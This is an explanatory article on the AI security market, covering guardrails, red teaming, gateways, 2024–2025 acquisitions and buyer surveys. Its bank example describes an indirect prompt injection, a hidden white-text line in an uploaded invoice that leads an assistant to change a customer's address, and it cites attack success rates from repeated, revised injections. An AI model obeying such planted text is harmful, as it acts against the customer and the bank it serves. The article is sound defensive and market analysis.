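# The market for AI security products: acquisitions and the use of several vendors for layered protection

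## What AI security products do

AI security products are software and services that protect AI systems, or an organisation's use of them, against attack, misuse and data leaks. Most buyers are companies that have put a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers) behind a website or inside their own operations. Some products examine a model before anyone uses it, while others filter its inputs and outputs, limit what the system may do, or record what it does. Specialist start-ups created most of these products, and from 2024 larger security companies bought many of those start-ups.

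The term "AI security product" causes confusion because security companies also sell products that use AI to do older work, such as sorting alerts or finding flaws in code. NIST, the US standards agency, separates the two in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which treats securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting attackers who use AI as three overlapping areas. A tool that stops a bank's chatbot from leaking account numbers is an AI security product, but one that uses AI to summarise alerts for the bank's security staff is not. The analyst James Berthoty, in *AI Security Market Report* (2025), put "AI for security" on the same map as the products that protect AI. He doubted that the whole map amounts to a category, since older security tools already do something similar in nearly every part of it.

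### A bank's assistant and a doctored invoice

Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website. Customers can type questions and upload documents, and the assistant can call the bank's internal tools to look up a balance, list transactions, change a postal address or set up a payment. The assistant is an agent because it can take actions as well as answer questions. Berthoty rated the risk of a plain chatbot as fairly low, but higher if the system can look up further data, and higher still if it can act on a user's behalf.

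A prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. For example, a customer uploads a builder's invoice and asks an AI assistant whether she has already paid it. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice, in white type on a white page, to change the postal address on the account. The model receives the question and the invoice together, and nothing in the text reliably separates instructions from material to read, so the assistant may change the address.

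The invoice is an indirect injection because its instruction arrives in outside content. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation, as when a customer persuades a bank's assistant to refund a fee against the bank's rules. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 direct-injection scripts on five models across ten kinds of customer service. Splitting an instruction into harmless-looking pieces and having the model put them together worked most consistently. Zhang's models had no tools and read no documents, so the results are weak evidence about attacks like the invoice. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses AgentDojo, a test suite that is closer to the invoice case because it includes a simulated banking environment where the attacker's instruction is in the output of a tool that the agent consults during a legitimate task.

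Prompt injection ranks first on the 2026 list of the ten most critical risks for language-model applications from OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners had put it first for the third year running, although the number of recorded incidents is fairly low.

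### Before the launch

The bank first has to choose a model. If it downloads one to run on its own machines, it can use a model scanner to check the files for known flaws and malicious code. Some model files, such as those in Python's "pickle" format, can run commands on the computer that opens them. The bank can refuse to load a file that fails the scan. Related tools compile a bill of materials that records the model's origin, the data its makers used and the other software it depends on. These tools don't predict what the model will do when it reads the invoice. Many banks would have no file to scan, because by mid-2025, according to Berthoty, most companies were calling models that a provider hosts.

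Next the bank connects the model to its databases and tools. At this stage it can use posture management products, which build an inventory of AI systems and their settings. Wiz, a cloud security company, coined the term "AI security posture management" for a service that scanned a customer's cloud accounts, without installing software on each machine, and listed which models ran where. Later versions also covered the notebooks and data pipelines that developers use. Such a product could find a test copy of the assistant that a team had left open to the internet with access to real accounts. It can prevent an attack only if someone, or an automatic rule, then closes the opening. It would not detect the doctored invoice, because it checks settings rather than conversations and the invoice changes no settings.

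Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before others do. People can do it by hand or use software to do it at scale. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes IBM's guardrail system, calls automated red teaming mostly an offline or one-off exercise and compares it to a penetration test, the staged break-in that companies have long commissioned against their networks. A red team at the bank might upload 200 doctored invoices and count the address changes. If ten changes go through, the attack success rate is 5%.

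That figure needs a baseline. *LongPIBench* (2026) defines the rate as the share of contaminated inputs on which the injected task succeeds. It also runs the same tasks without an injection, because a model doing its ordinary task sometimes produces the result an attacker would want. On a paper-reviewing task, this happened in 3% of cases without an attack and in every case with one. For the bank, the baseline should be near zero for an address change that nobody asked for, but it will be higher for a wrong answer to "have I paid this?" A tester who ignores this will count the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

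The rate also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. With fixed injections, attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts, revising the text after each failure, attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. The rate for one agent, built on the model Kimi K2, rose from 0.59% to 95.41%. The higher figures count a task if any attempt on it worked, so they are not the success rate of a single attempt. However, attackers can often try repeatedly, since someone who can upload one invoice to a bank can usually upload another.

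Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, revised attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the aim was only to corrupt the answer, and on 7.90% of tasks where the agent had to change something in the application. A bank would want to see the two rates separately, because a misleading reply about an invoice and a changed address cause different losses.

Red teaming gives the bank a list of things to fix but doesn't block attacks itself. The list covers only the attacks that the testers thought to try, and it goes out of date when the bank swaps the model or adds a tool.

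### During a live request

Once the assistant is running, its calls to the model may pass through an AI gateway. *AI Gateways Reviews and Ratings*, on the research firm Gartner's product-review site, Peer Insights, defines this as an intermediary between applications and AI services that gives an organisation one central point for security, governance and observation. The bank can use it to log each request, cap spending, refuse models it has not approved and send text to a filter. The gateway cannot log or block calls that bypass it, such as those from a developer's script with its own access key. It also does not cover what the assistant does with the model's answer unless the bank routes tool traffic through it too. A gateway that only routes and counts requests will pass the invoice to the model unchanged.

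The filtering is the work of guardrails, controls outside the model that check inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. DeLuca and colleagues describe three kinds of detector in OneShield:

- Classification detectors label a passage as belonging to a category. At the bank, one could label the hidden line as an injection.
- Extraction detectors pick out particular content, such as 13 types of personal information, so that the system can mask another customer's account number in a reply.
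- Comparison detectors match text against reference documents, which would let the bank check a quoted interest rate against its published ones.

The detectors run in parallel, so the customer waits only for the slowest one. A separate policy component selects the response, such as masking the text or warning the user.

Where the bank puts the guardrail matters as much as how good it is. A guardrail that checks only what the customer types will miss an attack in the invoice. Even if it checks the invoice, it may not catch the attack, because a sentence like "please update the postal address" is ordinary in letters to a bank. Berthoty says that these attacks generally depend so much on context that matching them against known patterns works poorly.

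A stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as a customer's upload of a genuine letter about moving house. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a control wrongly blocks. Test sets such as XSTest, which DeLuca and colleagues list, measure this rate. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse. Even a low rate can mean many wrongly blocked requests, because nearly all traffic is legitimate. If the assistant gets 20,000 legitimate requests and 20 attacks a day, a guardrail that catches every attack but has a 1% false refusal rate blocks 200 legitimate requests, ten for every attack. A guardrail that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the bank can learn little from a vendor who quotes only that figure.

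Agent identity and permission controls are the last layer of protection before any damage. An agent acts through service accounts, access tokens and permissions that users delegate to it, as VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* notes, and an organisation that does not know which agent holds which credential cannot limit the harm. The bank could give the assistant credentials that work only for the signed-in customer and let it read transactions, but not change an address unless she confirms in her banking app. Even if the model then follows the hidden line in full, the address tool will reject the change. Unlike a guardrail, this protection works even when no detector has recognised the attack.

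If the assistant may change addresses freely, permissions won't catch a change prompted by the invoice instead of the customer, because the address tool receives the same request either way. Some vendors say they can detect the difference. For instance, Proofpoint's entry in Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* describes a product that evaluates whether an agent's actions match the user's intent, though this is the vendor's description, not a test result. A simpler remedy is to give the assistant fewer permissions. "Excessive agency", roughly the problem of an agent that can do more than its job needs, ranks third on the OWASP list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

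### Records, and the bank's own staff

Monitoring products track activity as it happens and raise alerts. Forty address changes in an hour, each just after an upload, would be a strong signal even if the guardrail had classified every request as harmless. The alert generally comes after the first few customers have lost something. Audit records then let the bank work out what happened, provided they contain enough detail. If the log holds the customer's question but not the text of the invoice, an investigator will see that the address changed but not why.

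AI governance platforms collect such records across an organisation. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* lists among their mandatory features an inventory of AI uses, audit trails, approval steps for new uses and the collection of test evidence. It also lists automatic enforcement of policy at runtime, which guardrails also do. Such a platform could show that the bank's risk committee approved the assistant in March and which tests it relied on. The platform covers only systems that people or discovery tools have registered, and the committee's approval doesn't show that the assistant will resist the invoice.

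Usage control addresses a separate problem, which is employees putting sensitive data into outside AI tools. For example, a bank employee might paste a customer's complaint, including the account number, into a public chatbot to get help with the reply. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Usage Control Reviews and Ratings* describes products that discover which outside AI tools staff use, including unapproved ones, and filter sensitive data in real time. Many work through a browser extension, which can warn the employee or block the paste. Usage control products do not protect the assistant on the bank's website, and that assistant's guardrails have no access to the employee's browser. Berthoty found coverage weak on developers' workstations, where AI coding tools run outside the browser. The products normally do not cover employees' own phones at all.

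### Complementary and redundant coverage

The bank will probably end up with several of these products, for two reasons. Usage control for the staff and a guardrail for the assistant give complementary coverage because they address different threats at different points, so neither can replace the other. Two guardrails from different vendors that both check the invoice for injected instructions give redundant coverage. The bank pays twice for the same job in the hope that one guardrail will catch what the other misses, and the benefit depends on how often both miss the same text.

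Some pairs of products, such as a guardrail and a permission limit, act at different points but reduce the harm from the same hidden instruction. Their weaknesses differ. Clever wording can get an instruction past the guardrail, but the permission limit applies however the instruction is worded.

Market consolidation can also be confused with vendor reduction, in which a customer chooses to use fewer suppliers. Suppose the bank buys red teaming from one start-up and guardrails from another, and a platform vendor, a large supplier that sells many security functions as one suite, acquires both. The market has consolidated, and the bank has one fewer supplier without having chosen to. If the bank instead cancels the guardrail contract and switches on a similar feature in a suite it already owns, it has reduced its vendors, but the market has as many suppliers as before. A bank's supplier count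 can also rise while the market consolidates, if the bank adds new tools faster than acquirers merge the firms behind its old ones.

### How Gartner divides the market

Gartner's count of spending on "securing AI" excludes security products that merely use AI, according to *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026), an article in the trade outlet IT Brief. In a forecast of August 2026, Gartner (2026) divided this market into four main areas: application security, usage control, governance platforms and gateways. Application security covers testing, exposure management and runtime defence for the AI applications that companies build themselves, so it includes most of what protects the bank's assistant. Gartner does not list agent identity or model scanning separately.

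| Segment | 2026 (US$ million) | 2027 forecast (US$ million) | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other securing AI | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Gartner forecasts spending of almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% on 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The 2026 figures are also partly a projection, because Gartner published them with four months of the year left. The four named areas make up only about 52% of the 2027 total. Gartner calls application security the largest category, but this excludes "other securing AI", which is more than two and a half times as large and which the release does not break down. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much companies will spend on the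 products described above.

The boundaries between segments are loose in practice too. Gartner's review site lists F5's AI Guardrails under gateways, and Lasso Security under both application security and usage control. The site's descriptions may be unreliable, since it describes Pillar Security as a tool for protecting blockchain assets, whereas Berthoty ranks the company among the leaders in protecting AI applications.

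Governance platforms and gateways build on systems that large companies already run for managing data and software interfaces, so Gartner thinks the established vendors will probably keep their lead in those segments. Start-ups are crowding into application security and usage control, and Gartner expects larger security companies to keep buying them.

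## How specialist companies were founded and bought, 2018 to 2025

Larger security companies began buying AI security specialists in earnest in August 2024. Some were well established by then. CalypsoAI started in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its early investors were backing AI in general, since few companies had a language model to protect. Paladin Capital Group, which led a $13 million funding round for CalypsoAI in 2020, recalls believing that AI would change people's lives and need new tools to keep it safe and secure. The venture arm of the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin also invested.

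Harvard academics founded Robust Intelligence a year after CalypsoAI to make AI systems more reliable, according to *Robust Intelligence*, a profile by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. Making the models of that period reliable was largely a matter of testing them. A bank's fraud model, for example, might read the amount, time and merchant code of a payment and return a score. A criminal could vary the size and timing of payments but could not give the model instructions. Testers mainly looked for unusual payments that the model would score wrongly, before the bank relied on it.

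Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt an attack on a language model. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies gave customers access to these models, while their employees pasted work into public chatbots. Testing before launch no longer covered enough of the risk, so the specialists moved towards filtering live traffic. Robust Intelligence sold an "AI firewall" that evaluated every input to and output from a model (CX Today, *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence*). CalypsoAI turned to securing language models and agents, and raised another $23 million in 2023. Lakera had products for both testing before launch and filtering live traffic. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025) describes Lakera Guard, which blocks malicious prompts, and Lakera Red, which uses an AI agent to probe an application for weaknesses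 and rank them by severity.

Protect AI was founded later, in 2022, and focused more on the components of AI systems. Its founders had led engineering teams at Amazon and Oracle, and its software helped customers monitor the layers and components of their machine-learning systems, according to GeekWire. It grew partly by buying smaller firms, first Rebuff and Huntr, then Laiyer AI and SydeLabs in 2024. Start-ups were therefore already buying one another before the big security companies began buying them. By April 2025 Protect AI employed around 120 people in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore.

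HiddenLayer, another early specialist, also published research that helped make the case for such products. According to GeekWire, it found that nearly three-quarters of companies had an AI-related breach in 2024. Because HiddenLayer sells protection against such breaches, it has a reason to count them generously, so the figure is weak evidence of how common serious breaches were.

The next group of founders built products for language models from the start. Aim Security was founded in 2022 and Prompt Security in 2023, according to CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025). Both sold usage control. SPLX was also founded in 2023, according to Security Buzz's *Zscaler’s SPLX Acquisition Marks the Next Phase in AI Lifecycle Security*. It offered automated red teaming, guardrails and an inventory of a customer's AI systems.

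### Why existing tools fell short

*Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an article by the research firm Forrester, gives the usual explanation for the gap, which is that older security tools do not recognize prompt injection, model tampering or the ways AI systems leak data.

The doctored invoice from the bank example shows why. A network firewall filters traffic mainly by its source, the service it is for and whether it matches a known attack. The invoice passes these checks because a signed-in customer is sending an ordinary file to a page meant for uploads. Endpoint software, which runs on laptops and servers, looks for malicious programs and odd behaviour by legitimate ones. But a model doesn't start a new program when it reads a hidden sentence, and if a provider hosts the model, the reading happens on a machine where the bank can't install anything. The first sign of trouble in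 the bank's own systems may be a request to change an address, sent by an assistant with permission to make such requests.

An older tool that can recognise an account number in an outgoing email may still miss one that an employee types into a chatbot, unless it also has access to the text entered in the browser.

Most of the companies making this argument had products to sell. Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) argued that traditional tools often fall short while announcing that the network equipment maker was buying a specialist, Robust Intelligence. Berthoty's doubts about whether AI security is a separate category help balance such claims. Cisco's plans suggest how both views can be partly right. It intended to add Robust Intelligence's checks to the security and networking products that already carried its customers' traffic. Those products were well placed to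 inspect prompts but had no detector to judge them. The start-ups had detectors, but each had to persuade customers to route traffic through another supplier.

### The purchases

Cisco announced on 26 August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence (Gately, 2024, *Cisco Acquiring Robust Intelligence for Enhanced AI Security*), and completed the purchase within a month. It had invested in the company a couple of years earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024).

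The next deal on a similar scale came eight months later, on 28 April 2025, when Palo Alto Networks (2025), one of the largest security companies, announced that it would buy Protect AI. The Israeli newspaper Globes had broken the news earlier that month, and its article *Palo Alto Networks mulls buying AI security co for $700m* named Prompt, Lasso, Apex and Aim as Israeli companies in the same field. Three of these four companies had buyers by September.

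Tenable, whose products find weaknesses in customers' systems, announced its purchase of Apex on 29 May 2025 (Tenable, 2025). In June, Snyk, which sells tools for checking code, bought Invariant Labs, a specialist in agent security. SentinelOne, an endpoint security company, agreed to buy Prompt Security in August. Cato Networks, which provides networking and security together as a cloud service, announced its first acquisition, Aim, in September.

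Three more deals followed that month. F5, whose equipment and software direct traffic to applications, bought CalypsoAI. On 16 September, Check Point, a long-established firewall maker, announced that it was buying Lakera, and CrowdStrike, another endpoint company, announced that it was buying Pangea. Pangea sold an AI gateway and a browser extension as well as filters for malicious prompts. CrowdStrike said the technology would block up to 99% of malicious prompts in under 30 milliseconds, but SiliconANGLE's account doesn't include a false refusal rate.

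Zscaler (2025), which checks its customers' internet traffic in the cloud, completed the run on 3 November with SPLX.

F5 gave a price in its acquisition announcement, while Palo Alto Networks, Tenable, Check Point and CrowdStrike reported what they had paid in later financial statements. Zscaler published only a combined figure for SPLX and Red Canary, a much larger company that monitors customers' networks for intruders. CRN gives a lower price for Prompt Security than CTech, an Israeli technology news site. The other figures are estimates.

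| Announced | Buyer and company bought | Function bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | Cisco: Robust Intelligence | Model testing, AI firewall | About $500m (estimate, Forrester) |
| 28 April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks: Protect AI | Model scanning, red teaming, runtime protection | $634.5m (Palo Alto Networks); press reports from over $500m (GeekWire) to $700m (CRN) |
| 29 May 2025 | Tenable: Apex Security | Control over AI that companies use or build | $47.8m, net of cash acquired (Tenable); about $105m (estimate, Forrester) |
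| August 2025 | SentinelOne: Prompt Security | Usage control, protection of AI tools | $180m (CRN); about $250m (estimate, CTech) |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks: Aim Security | Usage control, posture management | $300–350m (estimate, Forrester) |
| September 2025 | F5: CalypsoAI | Guardrails, red teaming | $180m (F5) |
| 16 September 2025 | Check Point: Lakera | Guardrails, red teaming | About $190m, net cash (Check Point); about $300m (press estimate, CRN) |
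| 16 September 2025 | CrowdStrike: Pangea | Guardrails, gateway, usage control | $222.7m, net of cash acquired (CrowdStrike); $260m (press report, SiliconANGLE) |
| 3 November 2025 | Zscaler: SPLX | Discovery of AI systems, red teaming, governance | No separate figure; $692.0m together with Red Canary (Zscaler) |

### What the prices measure

The reported prices for Protect AI differ by as much as $200 million, and much of the difference may come from what is counted. Palo Alto Networks recorded a purchase price of $634.5 million, with $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in replacement awards, which are awards of its own shares that employees received in place of their stake in Protect AI. It issued $106.5 million of these awards in all, but the purchase price includes only the part that employees had earned before the sale. The company will record the rest as pay over the following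 years.

Cash plus all the awards comes to $713.9 million, close to CRN's figure of $700 million. Subtracting the $50.5 million in cash that Protect AI held from the official price gives a cost of $584.0 million. GeekWire's "north of $500 million" is consistent with all of these figures.

The same distinction probably explains part of the gap for Pangea. CrowdStrike's $222.7 million excludes both the $9.4 million of cash and restricted cash it acquired with the company and awards for employees' later service. The gap for Apex is harder to explain. Forrester's estimate is more than twice Tenable's figure, and the cash acquired accounts for only $2.0 million of the difference. Retention awards could make up some of the rest, but Tenable's accounts do not show an amount for them.

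Forrester counted eight buyers that had spent "upwards of $2.0 billion" in 18 months. The prices in its table add up to between $2.545 billion and $2.595 billion, and the eight deals were announced within about 13 months. Nearly three-fifths of that total comes from prices that Forrester marks as approximate or gives as a range. Using the companies' own figures wherever they exist, and either price for Prompt Security, the total is between about $2.26 billion and $2.38 billion, which is still above Forrester's $2.0 billion.

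Forrester's figures for Protect AI, Apex, Lakera and Pangea were all higher than those the buyers later published, partly because the buyers left out some costs. The estimates for Robust Intelligence and Aim, which total $800 million or more, can't be checked against company figures and may also be too high.

These deals were small for the security industry. In the same year, Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which manages passwords and access rights. The eight deals Forrester counted cost less than a tenth of the price of Wiz in total.

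### Why buyers bought

Forrester thinks the buyers wanted specialist staff, a faster route to market and some early success with large customers. Above all, it argues, they feared becoming the only major supplier with nothing to offer in AI security. The timing fits that last explanation, since four of the purchases came in September 2025. But trade events probably influenced some of the dates, as CrowdStrike held its annual conference that month.

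The buyers' accounts can be used to partly check the other motives. When one company buys another, it divides the price among the things it has acquired, such as software and customer contracts, and records the remainder as goodwill. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70.0 million, or 11% of the price, and assigned $515.8 million to goodwill, which it attributed mainly to Protect AI's workforce and the benefits it expected from combining the technology with its own products. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, about 6% of the price, and Tenable valued Apex's at $6.8 million, about 14%.

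High goodwill is normal when a large company buys a young one, so it is not strong evidence that the buyers were paying for people. In Palo Alto Networks' earlier purchases of Cider, Dig and Talon, three other security start-ups, technology made up 14%, 18% and 29% of the price. Goodwill also includes sales that the buyer hopes to make through its own sales force. The accounts do support the conclusion that the existing software alone did not justify these prices.

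The start-ups' existing customers may have added little to their value. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Tenable assigned no separate value to customer relationships in any of the three deals. By contrast, when Palo Alto Networks took over part of IBM's QRadar business, which sold a mature security product, it valued the customer relationships at $464.0 million. F5 expected CalypsoAI to make no material difference to its revenue. Large customers may have reassured buyers that a start-up's product worked, but the contracts were probably small.

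At least two of the buyers used acquisitions to add to AI security products that they had started themselves. Forrester's description of the buyers as choosing acquisitions instead of building from scratch is too simple for these two. Palo Alto Networks had launched its own collection of AI security products in 2024. Check Point already sold GenAI Protect, which tracks employees' use of AI applications, and planned to extend it with Lakera's technology.

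### Why founders sold

The reasons Forrester gives for selling have more to do with the wider economy. Governments were adopting protectionist policies and demanding that suppliers meet local requirements, which a small company can rarely afford to do in every country. Heads of security were also short of money. These pressures made selling early to a company with plenty of capital look sensible.

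Specialist companies also had difficulty reaching customers. Palo Alto Networks says that more than 70,000 organisations use its products, whereas Protect AI, which it bought, had about 120 staff. In the buyer's announcement, Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, gave Palo Alto Networks' scale and reach as a reason for joining it. He was unlikely to give an unflattering reason there, but this one is plausible. Neil MacDonald, an analyst at Gartner, told CRN that the largest mergers made it difficult for some smaller companies to compete.

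The companies also sold for much more than they had raised. Pangea had raised about $27 million and sold for roughly eight times that, according to CrowdStrike's figures. Lakera had raised about $31 million and sold for about six times as much. CalypsoAI had raised more than $40 million and sold for at most four and a half times that amount. The founders' share is unknown because the division of proceeds between founders, staff and investors is private, but these multiples help explain why investors would have supported a sale. Paladin, which had put over $27 million into CalypsoAI, welcomed the chance to return money to its own investors.

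Protect AI had raised $108.5 million in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI for reported $500M+* (2025), including $60 million in its last round, in 2024. GeekWire puts the company's value at the time of that round at $400 million and Globes at $460 million, but the difference may only be whether the new $60 million is counted. The sale price a year later was about 38% above the higher valuation.

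### How Protect AI became part of Prisma AIRS

On the day Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Protect AI, it also launched Prisma AIRS, a suite it described as building on its AI security products from 2024. The suite was to cover model scanning, risk assessment, posture management, protection of running applications and security for agents. Protect AI's technology would help complete the suite once the deal closed.

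At that point Protect AI was still selling its own products. One of them, Recon, tested new AI applications for vulnerabilities, according to Techzine's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI for more than $500 million*. When Palo Alto Networks completed the purchase on 22 July 2025, it listed AI red teaming, which Recon had provided, as part of the combined suite. Swanson, the start-up's founder, became vice-president of product for Prisma AIRS, the suite that was absorbing Protect AI.

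Protect AI was still using its own name two weeks after the sale was completed, when it and Palo Alto Networks had separate booths at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Neither the April announcement nor the July one named any Protect AI product that would close or keep its name. A company with a contract for Recon would want to know whether it could renew without buying the rest of Prisma AIRS. Palo Alto Networks also had its own products in the same field, so a customer might also ask which would be kept where two did the same job. Forrester advised customers to put such questions to their suppliers, including whether the new features would come with an existing product or cost extra.

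By autumn 2025, Protect AI's heads of sales, marketing and partner relations had left for similar jobs at Noma Security, a younger start-up in the same market, according to CRN's *10 Hot AI Security Startups To Know In 2025* (2025). The partner chief, Nick Crouch, had joined Protect AI only weeks before it agreed to the sale. Such departures matter if a buyer is paying largely for people, but these three worked in sales and marketing, where the buyer already had plenty of staff.

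Prompt Security kept its name longer, and still used it in 2026. CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* describes it, a year after the purchase, as one of the fastest-growing parts of SentinelOne's AI security business. A start-up's product can evidently keep selling after a larger company buys it, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

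Combining the products took time. Cato did not expect to have Aim's functions in its own service until early 2026. Forrester thought these integrations would probably go faster than most, because the start-ups were small and had few products, most of which already ran in the cloud.

### The companies that replaced them

New companies quickly took the place of those that had sold. One was Noma, which the three Protect AI executives joined. It was founded in 2023 and raised $100 million in July 2025, the month Protect AI's sale closed. Evolution Equity Partners, which had also invested in Protect AI, led the round.

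Four more of the ten start-ups that CRN chose that autumn had announced new funding during the year. Irregular, which tests advanced models, raised $80 million, and Aurascape, which secures employees' use of AI, raised $50 million. Descope, which manages agents' identities, added $35 million, and the red-teaming company Promptfoo raised $18.4 million. Including Noma's round, the five raised about $283 million, which is more than the price of any acquisition that September except perhaps Aim. CRN chose these companies because they were attracting attention, so their funding is not evidence of how the average start-up was doing.

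Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map*, a broader count, lists 466 vendors, of which 113 were founded in 2025, more than in any other year. It counts four acquisitions in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. By these figures, almost nine companies were founded in 2025 for each one acquired.

The map should be used with caution. Prompt Security is itself a vendor, and SentinelOne, one of the buyers, has owned it since 2025. The heading of its page gives 228 vendors, but the statistics below give 466, without explanation. A count of independent specialists would be considerably lower than 466, because that number includes acquired companies whose products still ship and 148 older security companies that repositioned themselves for AI, sometimes without changing their names.

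The 466 vendors also do very different things. The map lists 304 of them under observability and governance and 237 under runtime protection and guardrails. Many appear in both because the map records the categories each vendor claims to cover. A company that started in 2025 may have had a website and a prototype but no paying customers by December.

### What had consolidated by the end of 2025

Even with those discounts, there is no sign that the market consolidated into fewer independent suppliers. The map gives no figure for closures, but about 100 companies would have had to close in 2025 to keep the total from growing. If only half of the 113 new companies ever sold a product, that half would still outnumber the acquisitions of 2024 and 2025 combined by more than three to one.

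Large security companies now owned four of the five early specialists described above, all except HiddenLayer. A customer who had chosen Robust Intelligence, CalypsoAI, Lakera or Protect AI for its independence from those large companies now had a contract with one of them.

Ten different companies made the ten acquisitions, so guardrails and red teaming, which most of these start-ups sold, became part of several competing suites. F5 in effect replaced CalypsoAI as a supplier, leaving customers with about as many choices as before. Palo Alto Networks and Check Point already had AI security products, so their acquisitions were more likely to reduce customers' choices once they merged overlapping features. Much of that merging had yet to happen at the end of 2025.

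## Why organisations use several vendors: buying practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 organisations protected their AI systems mostly with security tools they already owned. The best evidence is the AI Security Decisions Report, a survey published in September by Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser, security specialists who maintain a public catalogue of AI security products. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) ranks the sources of protection that more than 300 respondents used. General-purpose security tools and processes came first, followed by features that AI and cloud providers build into their services, then controls that organisations built themselves. Products made specifically for AI security came last, which surprised Zeltser, given how many there are.

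SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) describes a survey in which Yu and Zeltser asked ten questions, covering which AI assets an organisation regards as open to attack, which of those have at least one dedicated control, who decides how to secure AI, and where the controls come from. Anyone whose job included securing AI could answer anonymously through a public link, so the respondents selected themselves. People who follow AI security closely were probably the most likely to take part, and their employers may own more specialist products than most. If so, such products are even less common elsewhere. The ranking of control sources reflects how often respondents used each one and doesn't measure how well it works.

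A survey in *The Attack Surface* by Darktrace, which sells security products, found something similar. To protect against the risks of generative AI, 60% of organisations said they used identity or role-based controls on access to AI tools, and 54% said they used data loss prevention, which stops sensitive data from leaving. Companies had both kinds of control long before they had language models. Only 34% said they filtered prompts or otherwise checked inputs and outputs.

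Older tools leave some parts of an AI system poorly protected. In Yu and Zeltser's survey, the three assets least likely to have a dedicated control were the ones agents depend on to work. In the bank's assistant, these would be the software that connects the model to the address tool, the text passing through the model (including the doctored invoice), and the credentials the assistant uses to act. Respondents most often named the last two as their biggest worries.

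Other surveys also found few specialist controls in use. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 302 heads of security for *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), and only 17% of the 70 who answered a question on AI controls had guardrails for agents' actions in use. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71% of heads of security had not tested their AI systems at all. Many organisations would be adding their first specialist product to older tools, so they would have several vendors before they bought a second AI security product.

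### Vendor counts and spending plans

None of these surveys reports how many AI security vendors an organisation uses. The closest counts cover broader groups of products. The IBM Institute for Business Value, IBM's research arm, worked with Palo Alto Networks and counted security tools of every kind for *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend* and its 2026 follow-up, *Elusive threats, elastic defense*. Palo Alto Networks' *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* gives a separate count for cloud security.

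| Survey | What it covers | Average per organisation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value, 2024 | All security tools | 83 tools from 29 vendors |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, 2025–26 | All security tools | 73 tools from 22 vendors |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, 2025–26 | "AI solutions" | 27 from 10 vendors |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cloud security tools | 17 tools from 5 vendors |

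The drop from 83 tools to 73 does not show that organisations cut back, because IBM surveyed different people. The first survey covered security executives, while 400 of the 1,000 respondents to the second were chief executives, finance chiefs and other business leaders, who may know less about the tools. IBM does not define the 27 "AI solutions", which could include ordinary chatbots as well as products that protect them.

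BCG's survey is better evidence that organisations mix suppliers. BCG asked heads of security what kinds of provider they used for AI tools. 64% used AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, 63% used platform vendors, 39% large cloud companies, 29% security start-ups and 19% in-house systems. These shares add up to 214%, so the average respondent used about two kinds of provider. BCG's examples of start-ups include Abnormal AI and Darktrace, which are known mainly for using AI to catch attacks on email and networks. The answers therefore concern AI used for security at least as much as products that protect AI.

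Spending plans are similarly hard to interpret. For *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 security chiefs in October, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They did the survey for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and so benefits when companies buy new products. Of the respondents, 87% expected their security spending to rise in 2027, with most of the extra money going to tools. All seven of the most popular projects for 2027 involved AI, but the one with the most first-place votes was automating security analysts' work, which applies AI to older security tasks. Some respondents put securing their own AI systems first.

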